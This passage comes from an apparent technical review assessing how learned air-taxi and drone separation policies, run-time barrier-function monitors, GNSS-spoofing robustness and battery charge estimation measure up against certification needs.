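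The Buffalo group later moved from one vertiport to a whole fleet. In *Graph Learning-based Fleet Scheduling for Urban Air Mobility*, Paul, Witter and Chowdhury (2024) trained a policy to choose the next destination for each of 40 aircraft serving eight vertiports. The software blocks any destination that has no free parking or that the aircraft lacks the charge to reach. The simulation includes closed routes, late take-offs and aircraft breakdowns. On 100 unfamiliar twelve-hour days, the policy's profit averaged 34% of all the fares on offer, compared with 29% for a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate schedules.

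The learned policy needed 2.1 seconds of computing per simulated day, and the genetic algorithm needed 1,774 seconds. The genetic algorithm might still be fast enough in practice, since that is only about half an hour of computing for twelve hours of flying. The learned policy caused longer delays than the genetic algorithm, probably because delays did not directly reduce profit.

Other dispatch studies have similar goals. *Deep-Dispatch* (Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and Dulia, 2023) came close to the profit of an optimisation model across 36 test cases, but assumed that an aircraft could complete any flight and recharge fully within one time step. *Heterogeneous Vertiport Selection Optimization for On-Demand Air Taxi Services* (2026) reports average travel times 34 per cent shorter than under proportional allocation. These results are useful to an operator, but profit and travel time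 provide almost no evidence about safety.

Work on arrivals is closer to what a certifier needs. In *Self-organized arrival system for urban air mobility* (2024), each aircraft near the vertiport uses a learned policy to steer itself, without cooperating with the others. The researchers tested the policy with sensor noise and unfamiliar traffic, then flew it on small drones. *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026) instead puts one landing manager in control of all the incoming drones.

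### Separation policies before 2025

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built AAM-Gym to give researchers a common test. Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *AAM-Gym*, connected it to BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator that later researchers also adopted, and simulated air taxis on New York's helicopter routes. They counted near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which they defined as two aircraft passing within 150 metres of each other, and reported a risk ratio:

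risk ratio = NMACs with the policy ÷ NMACs without it.

The best policy had a risk ratio of 0.011 on the 100-aircraft scenario used in training, so it prevented about 99 per cent of the near collisions. On an unfamiliar scenario with 678 aircraft, the ratio was 0.49, and the policy prevented only about half.

Each policy flew each scenario 100 times. One of the three policies got exactly the same score every time, so its 100 runs of each scenario provide no more evidence than one run would. Repeated runs would add evidence only if something in the scenario changed between them.

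AAM-Gym allows comparisons with ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. A regulator would find those comparisons especially useful, but the 2022 results use a much weaker baseline, in which aircraft follow their flight plans and never react to traffic.

In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) trained a policy that could change altitude as well as speed. They tested it on 100 three-hour samples of New York traffic, with up to about 200 aircraft operating at once. Their study defined a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as passing within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The risk ratio was 0.05 when at least 95 per cent of the aircraft carried the policy. An older learned policy did better when 75 per cent or fewer carried the new one, as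 would be the case early in a gradual rollout.

### One policy from observation to score

*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes a separation policy in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. Every aircraft runs a copy of the policy, which can change only that aircraft's speed.

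Once a second, the policy receives the exact airspeed of its own aircraft and the exact difference between that and the desired speed. It also receives seven exact values for every other aircraft. Two are the distances left before the aircraft come within 500 feet, which counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and within 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), which counts as a loss of separation. The others are the sine and cosine of the direction to the other aircraft, a flag for whether separation is already lost, and the other aircraft's relative speed along and across the line between them.

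The 5-mile limit is the usual en-route spacing for airliners under radar control. That is a third of the length of a 15-mile air taxi trip, so the study's figures for loss of separation have little relevance to traffic in a city.

The network turns each aircraft's numbers into a token, which is a list of 128 numbers. The policy's own aircraft gets a token too. An encoder layer then lets each token draw on the others. From each token *i* it calculates two short lists of eight numbers, a query *q*ᵢ and a key *k*ᵢ, and the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

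*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ ÷ √8) ÷ Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ ÷ √8).

The weights for each token add up to one, and training determines which aircraft get the most weight. The layer does this 16 times in parallel with different parameters, combines the results and passes each token through a small network with 512 hidden units. The policy then uses its own token to compute a probability for each of three commands: slow down by 5 knots, hold speed, or speed up by 5 knots. It also uses that token to estimate future reward, an estimate needed only for training.

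This design works with any number of nearby aircraft, but one such layer has about 200,000 parameters, more than twice as many as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition. It would therefore be hard to prove much about the policy.

The reward has three cases. If no conflict is expected, the aircraft earns more the closer it is to its desired speed. If a conflict is expected or separation is already lost, the reward is

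−α₁(*L* − *T*)/*L* − α₂(*R* − *d*)/(*R* − *N*),

where *T* is the time until separation is lost, *L* is how far ahead the policy looks, *d* is the distance to the nearest aircraft, *R* is 5 nautical miles and *N* is 500 feet. The weights α₁ and α₂ are set by the designers, and each fraction stays between 0 and 1. With the nearest aircraft 2 nautical miles away, the second fraction is 0.61. In the third case, an NMAC, the penalty is 100 points.

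Aziz and Wei trained the policy on two routes that crossed at a random angle, with up to 20 aircraft. They used proximal policy optimisation, a common method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the network had estimated. It keeps training stable by giving no credit for changing an action's probability by more than 20 per cent in one round. Eight simulators each supplied 4,096 seconds of traffic per round for 200 rounds, a total of 76 days of traffic.

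The simulator removes both aircraft after an NMAC. It also removes any aircraft that has not arrived within 20 minutes of its expected time. Aziz and Wei set this limit because of battery constraints. Without a limit, a group of hovering aircraft might wait for one another forever. But a real aircraft with an exhausted battery remains an obstacle to others until it comes down. The reward does not penalize late removals, and none of the three published test metrics counts them. A policy could therefore look safer because the simulator removes some of its failures without counting them.

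The researchers compared networks with one, two and three encoder layers and trained each version three times from different random starting values. They also tested an older design that uses attention without a full transformer. The tests covered the training layout and three new ones.

| | Attention only | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training return | not given | 83.1 | 78.8 | 75.1 |
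| NMACs per episode | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Seconds of lost separation per episode, all pairs | 1,115 | 678 | 1,153 | 966 |
| Time within 10 knots of desired speed | 57% | 70% | 65% | 72% |

Aziz and Wei conclude that one layer is best. They suggest that the deeper networks may have needed more training, or that training may have favoured the reward for speed at the expense of safety. One layer earned the highest return and lost separation for the least time, but two layers had fewer near collisions. If each near collision is counted once for each aircraft, the published averages and standard deviations match 13 near collisions in 12,000 episodes for one layer and three in 12,000 for two layers. If the two versions were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. A certifier concerned mainly with collisions might therefore prefer two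 layers despite the lower return.

Route layout mattered more than the number of layers. The one-layer policy averaged 30 seconds of lost separation where three routes merged and 1,569 seconds on random routes, even though the random layout had at most half as many aircraft. A policy that can change only speed has few ways to resolve some of the encounters on random routes.

### Mixed fleets and noise

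Air taxi companies may train their policies separately and keep them secret. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated this with two delivery companies near Dallas. Each flew ten drones on crossing routes of about 10 km, and one company's drones were faster and had longer-range sensors. They counted any pass within 100 metres as a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They also wrote a fairly sophisticated rule-based policy that accounts for merging traffic and the aircraft behind.

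Pairing a learned policy with a rule-based one was safest, with 0.006 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode, compared with 0.77 for two rule-based policies and 0.22 for two learned ones. Sharifi and colleagues suspect that in dense traffic one learned policy's manoeuvre sometimes disrupts the others' decisions. The mixed pair earned less reward than two learned policies because the rule-based one changed speed inefficiently. When both policies were learned, the company with the weaker drones took longer to deliver, at 8.9 minutes against 7.2. For an air taxi, the extra time would use more battery.

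Noise can also affect the altitude a policy chooses. Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, simulated 136 aircraft flying among ten vertiports in South Austin, with a policy that chooses among five altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet. Flying higher reduces noise on the ground, but each extra 500 feet adds about 5 per cent to the energy used on a trip. When noise made up 20 per cent or more of the reward, aircraft crowded at 3,000 feet and stayed there even when they were in conflict.

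The researchers also compared a learned policy that gave noise 5 per cent of the weight with a simple rule that makes streams of traffic take turns at each intersection. The learned policy had 4.3 losses of separation (two aircraft coming within 150 metres of each other) per scenario. The simple rule had none, which its design guarantees.

The rule achieved this by making aircraft hover for 93 seconds on average. At the 362 kilowatts that Murthy and colleagues calculate for hovering, that would take 34 megajoules, about one and a half times the energy for a vertical take-off and landing. The learned policy never made an aircraft hover, but it made each one climb to a higher level about 11 times, compared with 1.5 times under the rule. A regulator would probably prefer the rule if every aircraft had enough charge to wait.

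Most of the Austin tests reused the training traffic. In a separate experiment, a policy trained on one traffic schedule averaged 0.68 losses of separation on that schedule and 0.94 on unfamiliar ones. After training on ten schedules, the policy did no worse on unfamiliar traffic.

### From episodes to flight hours

Researchers report events per episode, which is one run of the simulation, while certification targets are per flight hour. Suppose that 65 aircraft each fly 10 km at 20 metres a second in an episode. Each flight takes 500 seconds, so the episode contains

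65 × 500 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 9 flight hours.

A thousand episodes without an NMAC would therefore provide about 9,000 flight hours, and by the 3/*T* rule the true rate could still be about 3 per 10,000 flight hours. Supporting a rate of one per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without an NMAC, or about 330 million episodes.

Published policies are not yet close to a clean record. Average flight times allow a rough conversion for two of the studies.

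| Policies | Event | Events per episode | Flight hours per episode | Flight hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifi and colleagues, two learned | Within 100 m | 0.22 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Same study, two rule-based | Within 100 m | 0.77 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Same study, one of each | Within 100 m | 0.006 | 2.4 | 390 |
| Murthy and colleagues, learned | Within 150 m | 4.3 | 22 | 5 |
| Same study, taking turns | Within 150 m | 0 | 24 | No events |

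Real traffic should produce fewer events, because researchers crowd aircraft together to test their policies. Most near collisions also don't end in a collision, but even if only one in 100 did, two fleets with learned policies would have a collision about every 1,200 flight hours. The thresholds also affect the comparison. If aircraft at the same height pass each other at random distances, a 150-metre threshold gives 50% more events than a 100-metre one.

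Even 330 million clean episodes would be evidence only about the simulator. In AAM-Gym and the Austin study, the simulated air taxi flies like a Eurocopter EC135, a conventional helicopter. If a real eVTOL aircraft takes longer to slow down, every episode contains the same error, and running more episodes only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

### What a certifier would still need

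The usual metrics leave out much of the evidence a certifier would want.

| Usual metric | Evidence a certifier would ask for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Results for each safety requirement separately | Limits on each hazard, because gains on one term can hide losses on another |
| Delay | The longest waits, and the charge left after them | Worst cases, including aircraft that the simulator removed |
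| NMAC count | A rate per flight hour for the exact network that will fly, across its whole design domain | Flight hours, an agreed distance, and the share of near collisions that become collisions |
| Battery use | Energy left at landing on every flight, including diversions | Aged batteries, cold weather, headwinds and closed pads |

The easiest way to improve these benchmarks would be to choose a better baseline. A certifier wants to know whether a learned policy is safer than the system an operator would otherwise install, which might be ACAS X, a solver or a well-spaced queue. Most of the separation studies instead compare the learned policy with aircraft that ignore traffic or with another learned policy. The Dallas and Austin studies used working conventional rules as baselines, and the conventional rule was safer in Austin.

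Aziz and Wei report averages over three networks trained from different random seeds, and Sharifi and colleagues report averages over five, but an aircraft will carry only one network. A certifier would need the number of near collisions for each network, because an average doesn't show whether the one-layer transformer's 13 near collisions were spread across its three networks or all came from one.

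Faults and weather appear mostly in the scheduling studies. Paul and colleagues close routes and ground aircraft at random, but the closures are independent, whereas a storm would close several routes at once. The separation studies include almost no weather. Brittain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the simulator would need to include weather and delayed responses before their policy could be used in the real world.

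Their 2023 study tested communication loss. Some aircraft received no information about other traffic for their entire flight, and the risk ratio rose as more aircraft lost contact. However, the simulated failures were independent across aircraft. A failed ground station could cut off every aircraft near a vertiport, where they fly closest together, at the same time.

For aircraft with a pilot on board, the benchmarks' largest gap is pilot non-compliance. The nearest equivalent is the unequipped aircraft in the 2023 study, which is easy to predict because it keeps to its planned speed and altitude. A real pilot may respond late or do the opposite of what the policy advises. If two aircraft are closing at 50 knots and a pilot takes eight seconds to respond, the distance between them shrinks by 206 metres, more than the 500-foot (152-metre) NMAC distance. In that time, the transformer policy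 would have issued eight more pieces of advice, each based on a situation that the pilot's delay had changed.

### What benchmarks are good for

Researchers built these benchmarks to compare methods, not to certify aircraft. A shared simulator lets them change one thing at a time, such as the number of encoder layers, and measure its effect.

Benchmarks can also reveal failures early and with little computing. Sharifi and colleagues needed about ten seconds of computing per training episode, so at 0.22 NMACs per episode, a developer would see the first one in less than a minute on average. AAM-Gym showed in 2022 that a policy could prevent nearly every near collision in familiar traffic but only half in unfamiliar traffic. Later researchers varied their training traffic more, and the Austin results suggest that this helps. The Austin tests also revealed the crowding at 3,000 feet before anyone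 had flown the policy. A poor score is stronger evidence than a good one, because a policy that fails in a simulator easier than real traffic is unlikely to do better in real traffic.

A good score becomes more useful if a certified monitor can take over from the policy. Flying 3,000 hours without a takeover would support a limit of one takeover in 1,000 hours. That is about 330 nine-hour episodes, close to the 300 that Sharifi and colleagues ran in testing. But researchers would have to count every time the policy crossed the monitor's threshold, which happens long before two aircraft come within 150 metres of each other. They would also have to keep late aircraft in the simulation until those aircraft landed or ran out of charge.

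## Can a monitor keep aircraft apart when position data are wrong?

The benchmark policies nearly always received exact positions, but policies in service would not. Aircraft determine their position mainly from satellite signals, and reflections off tall buildings can shift a reported position by tens of metres. Attackers can also transmit counterfeit signals (spoofing). A certified monitor that relies on the same position reports as the learned policy inherits the same errors.

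If the designer knows how large the position errors can be, the monitor can allow for the worst error within that limit. It also needs a minimum distance to enforce between aircraft, which is only partly settled for air taxis.

### Separation limits and ACAS X

Vinogradov and colleagues expect the first air taxis to have pilots and to follow today's flight rules. Controllers keep aircraft apart under instrument rules, while pilots flying under visual rules watch for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them. "Well clear" has no formally defined distance.

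Aircraft that separate themselves automatically would need new rules, and Vinogradov and colleagues reproduce notional minimum distances for them. These aircraft would stay at least 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) to the side of a piloted aircraft flying under visual rules, or 450 feet (140 metres) above or below it. The minimums rise to 3 miles (4,800 metres) and 1,000 feet (300 metres) if the piloted aircraft is flying under instrument rules. Two automated aircraft might fly about 300 feet (90 metres) apart vertically or one behind the other, but nobody has yet defined that standard.

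None of the 62 papers in the review examines a corridor shared by piloted helicopters, partly automated aircraft and fully autonomous ones. Vinogradov and colleagues suggest spacing all aircraft to suit the least capable one, or giving each kind its own altitude. They also point out that the error budgets behind current separation research leave out spoofing and jamming.

The review excludes small drones, and researchers who study them choose their own limits. Sharifi and colleagues, for example, treat anything within 500 metres as too close.

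The ACAS X family is more mature, but it is meant to prevent collisions after ordinary spacing has failed, so it does not establish how closely air taxis may routinely fly.

| Version | Intended aircraft | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | Current standard dates from 2023; FAA approval guidance due in April 2027 |
| ACAS Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | Standard dates from 2020; FAA equipment order signed in February 2026; guidance due in June 2028 |
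| ACAS sXu | Small drones | No document on the FAA's June list of planned approvals |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and eVTOL aircraft | Standard still in draft |

The FAA's March 2026 status report lists the signature for ACAS Xu, and its June 2026 report gives the other FAA dates. ACAS Xr matters most for air taxis. NASA and its partners flew it with two crewed rotorcraft in October 2023 (Rorie and Smith, *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, 2024). A draft of the European edition was open for comment in March (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026).

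On 16 September 2025, two X3-F eVTOL aircraft built by XPeng AeroHT, a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, collided during a formation rehearsal for the Changchun Air Show. One landed safely, and the other caught fire on landing. Song reported in *Xpeng Flying Cars Collide Injuring Passenger at Air Show Rehearsal* that at least one passenger was injured, and quoted the company as blaming insufficient distance between the aircraft. The company also said that it was still investigating the specific cause, according to Unmanned Airspace. Ten days after the accident, it had released no further details, according to AIN's *No Answers Yet About Xpeng's eVTOL Accident at Chinese Air Show* (2025). Bad position data could explain the insufficient distance, but a pilot's error or a software fault could explain it equally well.

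### A barrier function for two aircraft

A control barrier function reduces the traffic situation to one number, *h*, which measures the safety margin. The controller must keep *h* at or above zero. Zongo and Wei (2026) built a control barrier function for small drones in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*.

They begin with the safe set, which contains every state in which all aircraft are at least a distance *D* apart. Distance alone would give a late warning, so their function also includes how fast the gap is changing:

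*h* = ‖*r*‖² − *D*² + α(*r* · *v*).

Here *r* is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, *v* is its relative velocity, and α is a weight in seconds. The product *r* · *v* is negative when the aircraft are getting closer. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, *d* metres apart and closing at *c* metres a second, the function becomes

*h* = *d*² − *D*² − α*dc*.

Suppose the limit is 100 metres, α is 5 seconds, and two drones are 250 metres apart and closing at 40 metres a second. Each drone's reported position may be wrong by up to 30 metres and its reported speed by up to 1 metre a second. In the worst case, each drone is 30 metres nearer to the other than reported and flying 1 metre a second faster.

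| | As reported | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* | 250 m | 190 m |
| Closing speed *c* | 40 m/s | 42 m/s |
| *d*² − *D*² | 52,500 | 26,100 |
| α*dc* | 50,000 | 39,900 |
| Margin *h* | 2,500 | −13,800 |

The reported state is just inside the boundary, but the true state could be well outside it. The margin would reach zero at 241 metres if the data were exact, but with these errors the monitor has to act at a reported distance of 310 metres. Allowing for the errors therefore takes up 69 metres of airspace.

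The function is less reliable for aircraft that are already too close. Two drones 90 metres apart and moving apart at 20 metres a second have a margin of 7,100, even though they are closer than the limit allows. A monitor should therefore also check the distance.

A flight computer makes decisions at intervals, so Zongo and Wei compare the margin at one step, *h*ₖ, with the margin at the next:

*h*ₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)*h*ₖ.

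With γ set to 0.2 and one-second steps, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth of its current value each second, so a margin that starts above zero stays above zero.

This works only if the aircraft can always carry out some command that meets the condition. In the example, the reported margin is 2,500 and must not fall below 2,000. The drones in the study can change speed by at most 2.57 metres a second in each step. If one slows by that much, the distance after a second is 213 metres and the margin is about −4,600. Holding speed or speeding up is worse, so no available command meets the condition, even with perfect position data.

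### Correcting the command or correcting the picture

Zongo and Wei tested their function on a learned policy trained with accurate positions. In each simulated episode, about 65 drones modelled on Amazon's MK30 flew crossing and merging routes, cruising at 20 metres a second. Once a second, the policy sent each drone a command to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if they came within 100 metres of each other horizontally.

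The researchers then corrupted what the policy observed, using the formula

*o* = (1 − *R*)*s* + *R*ξ,

where *s* is the true state, *o* is the observed state, and ξ is a misleading state that an imaginary adversary chooses. In ξ, each position coordinate may be wrong by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 metres a second. The adversary makes gaps look wider and closing speeds look lower than they are. *R* runs from 0 to 1 and sets the severity, so *R* = 0.5 gives the errors in the worked example.

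The true value of *R* is not available to the software, so the designer chooses a ceiling, *R*max, and the software works out a dangerous traffic picture that would still fit the reports. Zongo and Wei used that picture in two ways.

The action filter checks whether the policy's command meets the barrier condition in the worst case. If the command fails, the filter substitutes the nearest command that passes. If no command passes, it uses the one that comes closest to passing.

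The observation filter gives the policy the worst-case observation instead of the reported one, and the drone then carries out the policy's command unchanged.

The rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with the action filter was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without it, whatever ceiling the researchers assumed. With *R*max at 1 and little real error, the filter overrode every command and still did not improve safety.

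The observation filter worked much better. These are the NMACs per episode with *R*max at 0.7, averaged over 100 episodes at each level of error:

| True error level *R* | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei report an average of 0.24 without the filter and 0.02 with it, a reduction of 90 per cent. These averages appear to include error levels that the table omits. The average minimum distance between drones also rose, from 250 to 375 metres. The filter helped even when *R* was 1 and the true errors were larger than the ceiling allowed.

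With accurate data, the filter seems to have done harm, since NMACs rose from about two in 100 episodes to about eight. The difference could be chance, since two equally safe systems would split ten events at least that unevenly about one time in nine. But the NMAC rate with accurate data also rose when *R*max was 1, and Zongo and Wei attribute such increases to excessive caution. If the ceiling is too low, the filter does little. At *R*max = 0.1, its results approached those of the unprotected policy once *R* reached 0.25.

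An episode contains roughly nine flight hours, so 0.02 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per episode is about one every 450 flight hours. That is far better than the unfiltered average of one every 38 hours, but still far from a certification target.

### Why the overrides failed

Zongo and Wei blame a mismatch between the barrier and the policy. The barrier looks one second ahead, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. An override can interrupt a sequence that would have resolved the conflict.

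Results at different values of the weight α support this explanation. With α at 1 second, the action filter intervened late and NMAC rates were moderate. At 20 seconds, it intervened early and often, and did worse than no filter.

The formula itself may also give misleading results when α is large. If α is 20 seconds and two drones are closing at 20 metres a second, the margin is −50,000 at a distance of 200 metres and −47,500 at 150 metres, so the function rates the drones as safer when they are closer. This happens whenever *d* is less than α*c*/2, so a filter with a high α can approve commands that increase the danger.

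The observation filter performed about equally well at every value of α. Zongo and Wei present this as a sign of robustness, but α does not appear in their formulas for the worst-case positions and speeds, so changing it could not have affected the policy's inputs.

The researchers found that at least one of the three commands nearly always met the barrier condition, and concluded that a lack of safe actions was not the problem. That conclusion needs care because they measured this as a share of all decisions. With 65 drones flying for 500 seconds, an episode has 32,500 decisions. If only 0.1 per cent of those had no acceptable command, there would be about 32 such moments per episode, more than enough to include the seconds before every NMAC.

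The worst-case formula can also overstate the distance between two drones, because it moves each one by the full allowance in both the east–west and north–south directions, even when their positions almost match in one of them. Suppose that one drone appears 150 metres east and 10 metres north of another, and the allowance is 42 metres per drone in each direction. The formula puts the first drone 66 metres east and 74 metres south of the second, a distance of 99 metres. In the true worst case, they are only 66 metres apart, with neither drone north of the other. The policy could therefore act on a less dangerous situation than the position reports allow, and a certifier would want the designer to correct this first.

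Zongo and Wei list further limits. They assume that every heading is correct, because compasses and inertial sensors measure it without satellites. An attacker who could falsify headings might make a head-on encounter look like a harmless crossing. The policy must also respond sensibly to worst-case inputs that may never have appeared in its training. The extra caution also slows traffic, by an amount they did not measure.

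### A filter that depends on the policy

This experiment weakens one of the main attractions of run-time assurance, that the regulator can trust a small monitor instead of the network. The observation filter issues no commands, so if the network responds to observations that show danger by speeding up, the aircraft speeds up.

In terms of ASTM's standard practice, the observation filter is closer to an input manager than to a monitor with a backup. The learned policy is still the last thing keeping the aircraft apart. It would therefore still need the assurance level required for that function, and the developer would have to support it with proofs, tests or evidence about its training.

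Zongo and Wei acknowledge this. They note that the action filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy, and that a regulator who requires proof might prefer the filter despite its poor results. But the guarantee holds only if the true errors stay below the assumed ceiling, the other aircraft behave as the filter predicts, and one of the three commands is always good enough. The last condition fails in the head-on example.

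Supporters of independent monitors can fairly reply that the study tested a weak one. The researchers added its hand-designed barrier after training, and it could choose only among three speed changes. Zongo and Wei say their results do not show that barrier methods are ineffective in general.

A better barrier could account for how quickly the aircraft can slow down, as the handover rule for a Simplex monitor does. Suppose one drone is catching up with another at 10 metres a second and can slow by 2.57 metres a second every second. It needs about 20 metres to stop closing, so to stay 100 metres away it must start slowing by the time the gap is 120 metres. If each drone's data have errors of 30 metres in position and 1 metre a second in speed, the worst-case closing speed is 12 metres a second, and the monitor must act at a reported gap of 188 metres. Leaving aside reaction time, this rule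 keeps the drones at least 100 metres apart whatever the policy commands, provided that the drone in front holds its speed and the one behind does not reach its minimum speed first.

No speed rule can resolve the head-on case. The drones cannot fly slower than 7.5 metres a second, so they would still be closing at 15 metres a second. Turning would help much more. If both drones bank 30 degrees to the right at once, each flies a circle of radius *ρ* = *v*²/(*g* tan 30°), where *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Starting *d* metres apart, they come no closer than

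√(*d*² + 4*ρ*²) − 2*ρ*.

If the two drones are 250 metres apart, as reported, when they start to turn, and each is flying at 20 metres a second, they would come no closer than 146 metres. In the worst case, they are actually 190 metres apart and flying at 21 metres a second, and would come within 90 metres of each other, slightly under the 100-metre limit. Starting the turn at a reported distance of 263 metres would keep them 100 metres apart even in the worst case. The calculation assumes that both drones bank instantly and that neither turns into a third aircraft, which is a serious assumption in a busy corridor.

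Researchers have also trained barrier functions together with policies, so that each adapts to the other. According to Zongo and Wei, existing methods of this kind assume accurate position data. A learned barrier would itself need verification.

A designer could use both kinds of protection, with an observation filter to help the policy avoid conflicts and a conventional barrier to intervene late if the policy fails. The poor results for early overrides suggest that the barrier should intervene rarely. Zongo and Wei tested the two separately, so they provide no evidence on the combination.

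### Training against false positions

A developer can also prepare the policy for bad data during training. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) did this for similar drones and routes in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. They cite position errors of 10 to 60 metres among tall buildings, and spoofing attacks that succeeded 5 to 40 per cent of the time in field demonstrations. Drones broadcast positions from their own receivers, so a disturbance can corrupt both an aircraft's own position and the positions it receives from its neighbours.

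The researchers first trained a policy on accurate data. They then used its estimate of future reward to calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the policy's input would make the situation look worse, and shifted every number in that direction by the maximum allowed. This takes one calculation, whereas other methods search for the most harmful error by repeated trial.

In a second round of training, the policy received these false observations with a probability that rose in stages to 50 per cent. Zongo and colleagues added two penalties. One discouraged the policy from acting differently on false and accurate data, and the other kept it close to the original policy when the data were accurate. Both were necessary, because the policy had many NMACs even on accurate data when trained with only the first, and its performance fell sharply once more than about half the observations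 were false when trained with only the second.

The policy with both penalties kept near mid-air collisions (NMACs) close to zero until about 35 per cent of observations were false, compared with 25 per cent for the original policy. When 95 per cent were false, it had about five NMACs per episode and the original had about 18.

These figures are not comparable with those for the filters. In the training study, a percentage of observations are completely false and the rest are exact, while in the filter study every observation is wrong by the same fraction. The adversaries also differ, and the one in the training study can falsify headings by up to 5 degrees as well. Both studies allowed position errors of 60 metres, but near the most severe setting the unprotected policy had about 18 NMACs per episode in one and 0.67 in the other, so the assumed form of the error can evidently matter more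 than its size.

Zongo and colleagues also derive a limit on how much expected reward the policy can lose to false data. The limit does not cover collisions, and it is loose. When 35 per cent of observations are false, the formula multiplies the possible loss from one bad decision by about 35, so the limit is of little use unless the policy acts almost identically on false and accurate data.

Like the observation filter, robust training improves the policy but provides no guarantee independent of the policy. The two could work together, with the filter ensuring that danger appears in the policy's observations and training shaping how the policy responds. Zongo and Wei expect them to be complementary but have not tested them together.

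### Errors that grow slowly

A patient attacker could defeat both methods. In a drag-off attack, the spoofer first matches the genuine satellite signal, then moves the reported position away from the true one slowly enough to look plausible. Zongo and colleagues trained their policy against errors that occur independently each second, and expect its advantage to shrink against a persistent attack.

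A drag-off attack also violates the assumption behind the worst-case analysis. If the reported position drifts by 1 metre a second, the speed error stays within the filter study's limit of 2 metres a second. But the position error reaches the 42-metre allowance for *R*max = 0.7 after 42 seconds, and grows to 300 metres after five minutes. A barrier that relies on that allowance would still show a positive margin while the aircraft converged.

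When satellite-based position reports are wrong, the monitor needs a measurement that does not come from satellites, because software cannot fix the problem by reprocessing the same reports. Vinogradov and colleagues recommend checking positions against several sources and combining aircraft broadcasts with radar, which does not depend on what other aircraft transmit. The FAA signed a revised equipment standard for air-to-air radar in February 2026, two days before its order for ACAS Xu.

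Suppose a drone's radar measures the gap ahead to within 10 metres. In the catching-up example, the monitor could wait until the measured gap was 138 metres instead of 188. It could also compare the radar distance with the broadcast positions. If they differed by more than their combined allowance of 70 metres, at least one source would be outside its declared limits. The monitor could then stop relying on the broadcasts before the drift grew larger.

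## Can a monitor know whether the battery will last until landing?

No instrument on an aircraft directly measures the energy left in its battery, so the battery computer has to infer it from current, voltage and temperature. A monitor therefore has no direct measurement to check the estimate against, as it has radar for a reported position. Even an accurate estimate does not show that the aircraft can land vertically, because a battery with energy left may be unable to release it fast enough.

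### Charge is not flight time

State of charge is the charge left in a battery as a percentage of its present capacity, which shrinks with age. Suppose two aircraft have batteries that each held 136 kilowatt-hours (kWh) when new, and both report 25 per cent. A battery that still has its full capacity holds 34 kWh, while one that has aged to 80 per cent of its original capacity holds 27 kWh.

How long that energy lasts depends on the phase of flight. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Lithium-Ion Battery Power Capability for eVTOL Aircraft*, use a notional flight with a 75-second take-off, 15 minutes of cruise and a 105-second landing. They measure current in units of C, where 1 C would empty a full battery in an hour. Cruise needs 1.48 C, while take-off and landing each need 5 C. The landing alone therefore uses

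5 × 105 ÷ 3,600 = 14.6 per cent

of the battery's capacity, as much as six minutes of cruise.

The landing also comes when the voltage is low. *A Lightweight Transfer Learning-Based State-of-Health Monitoring with Application to Lithium-ion Batteries* (2025) describes the typical pattern: cell voltage drops sharply at take-off, partly recovers and then declines in cruise, and drops sharply again at landing. A cell's voltage under load is roughly

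*V* = *U* − *IR*,

where *U* is its resting voltage, *I* the current and *R* its internal resistance. *U* falls as the cell empties, and *R* rises with age and in the cold.

For example, a 2.5 ampere-hour cell might have to stay above 3 volts. At 20 per cent charge its resting voltage is 3.45 volts, and a landing at 5 C draws 12.5 amperes. If the resistance is 0.025 ohms, the voltage drops to 3.14 volts and the aircraft can land. In an old, cold cell with a resistance of 0.040 ohms, it drops to 2.95 volts, below the limit. In cruise the old cell would still deliver 3.30 volts, so nothing would look wrong until the aircraft began to land.

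### Estimating the charge

Coulomb counting, the simplest way to track charge, subtracts the current that has flowed out of the battery. Its errors accumulate, and it needs an accurate figure for the battery's capacity. The notional flight uses 62 per cent of the rated capacity. If the battery has lost a tenth of that capacity and the computer still uses the rated figure, it will show 38 per cent after landing when only 31 per cent remains.

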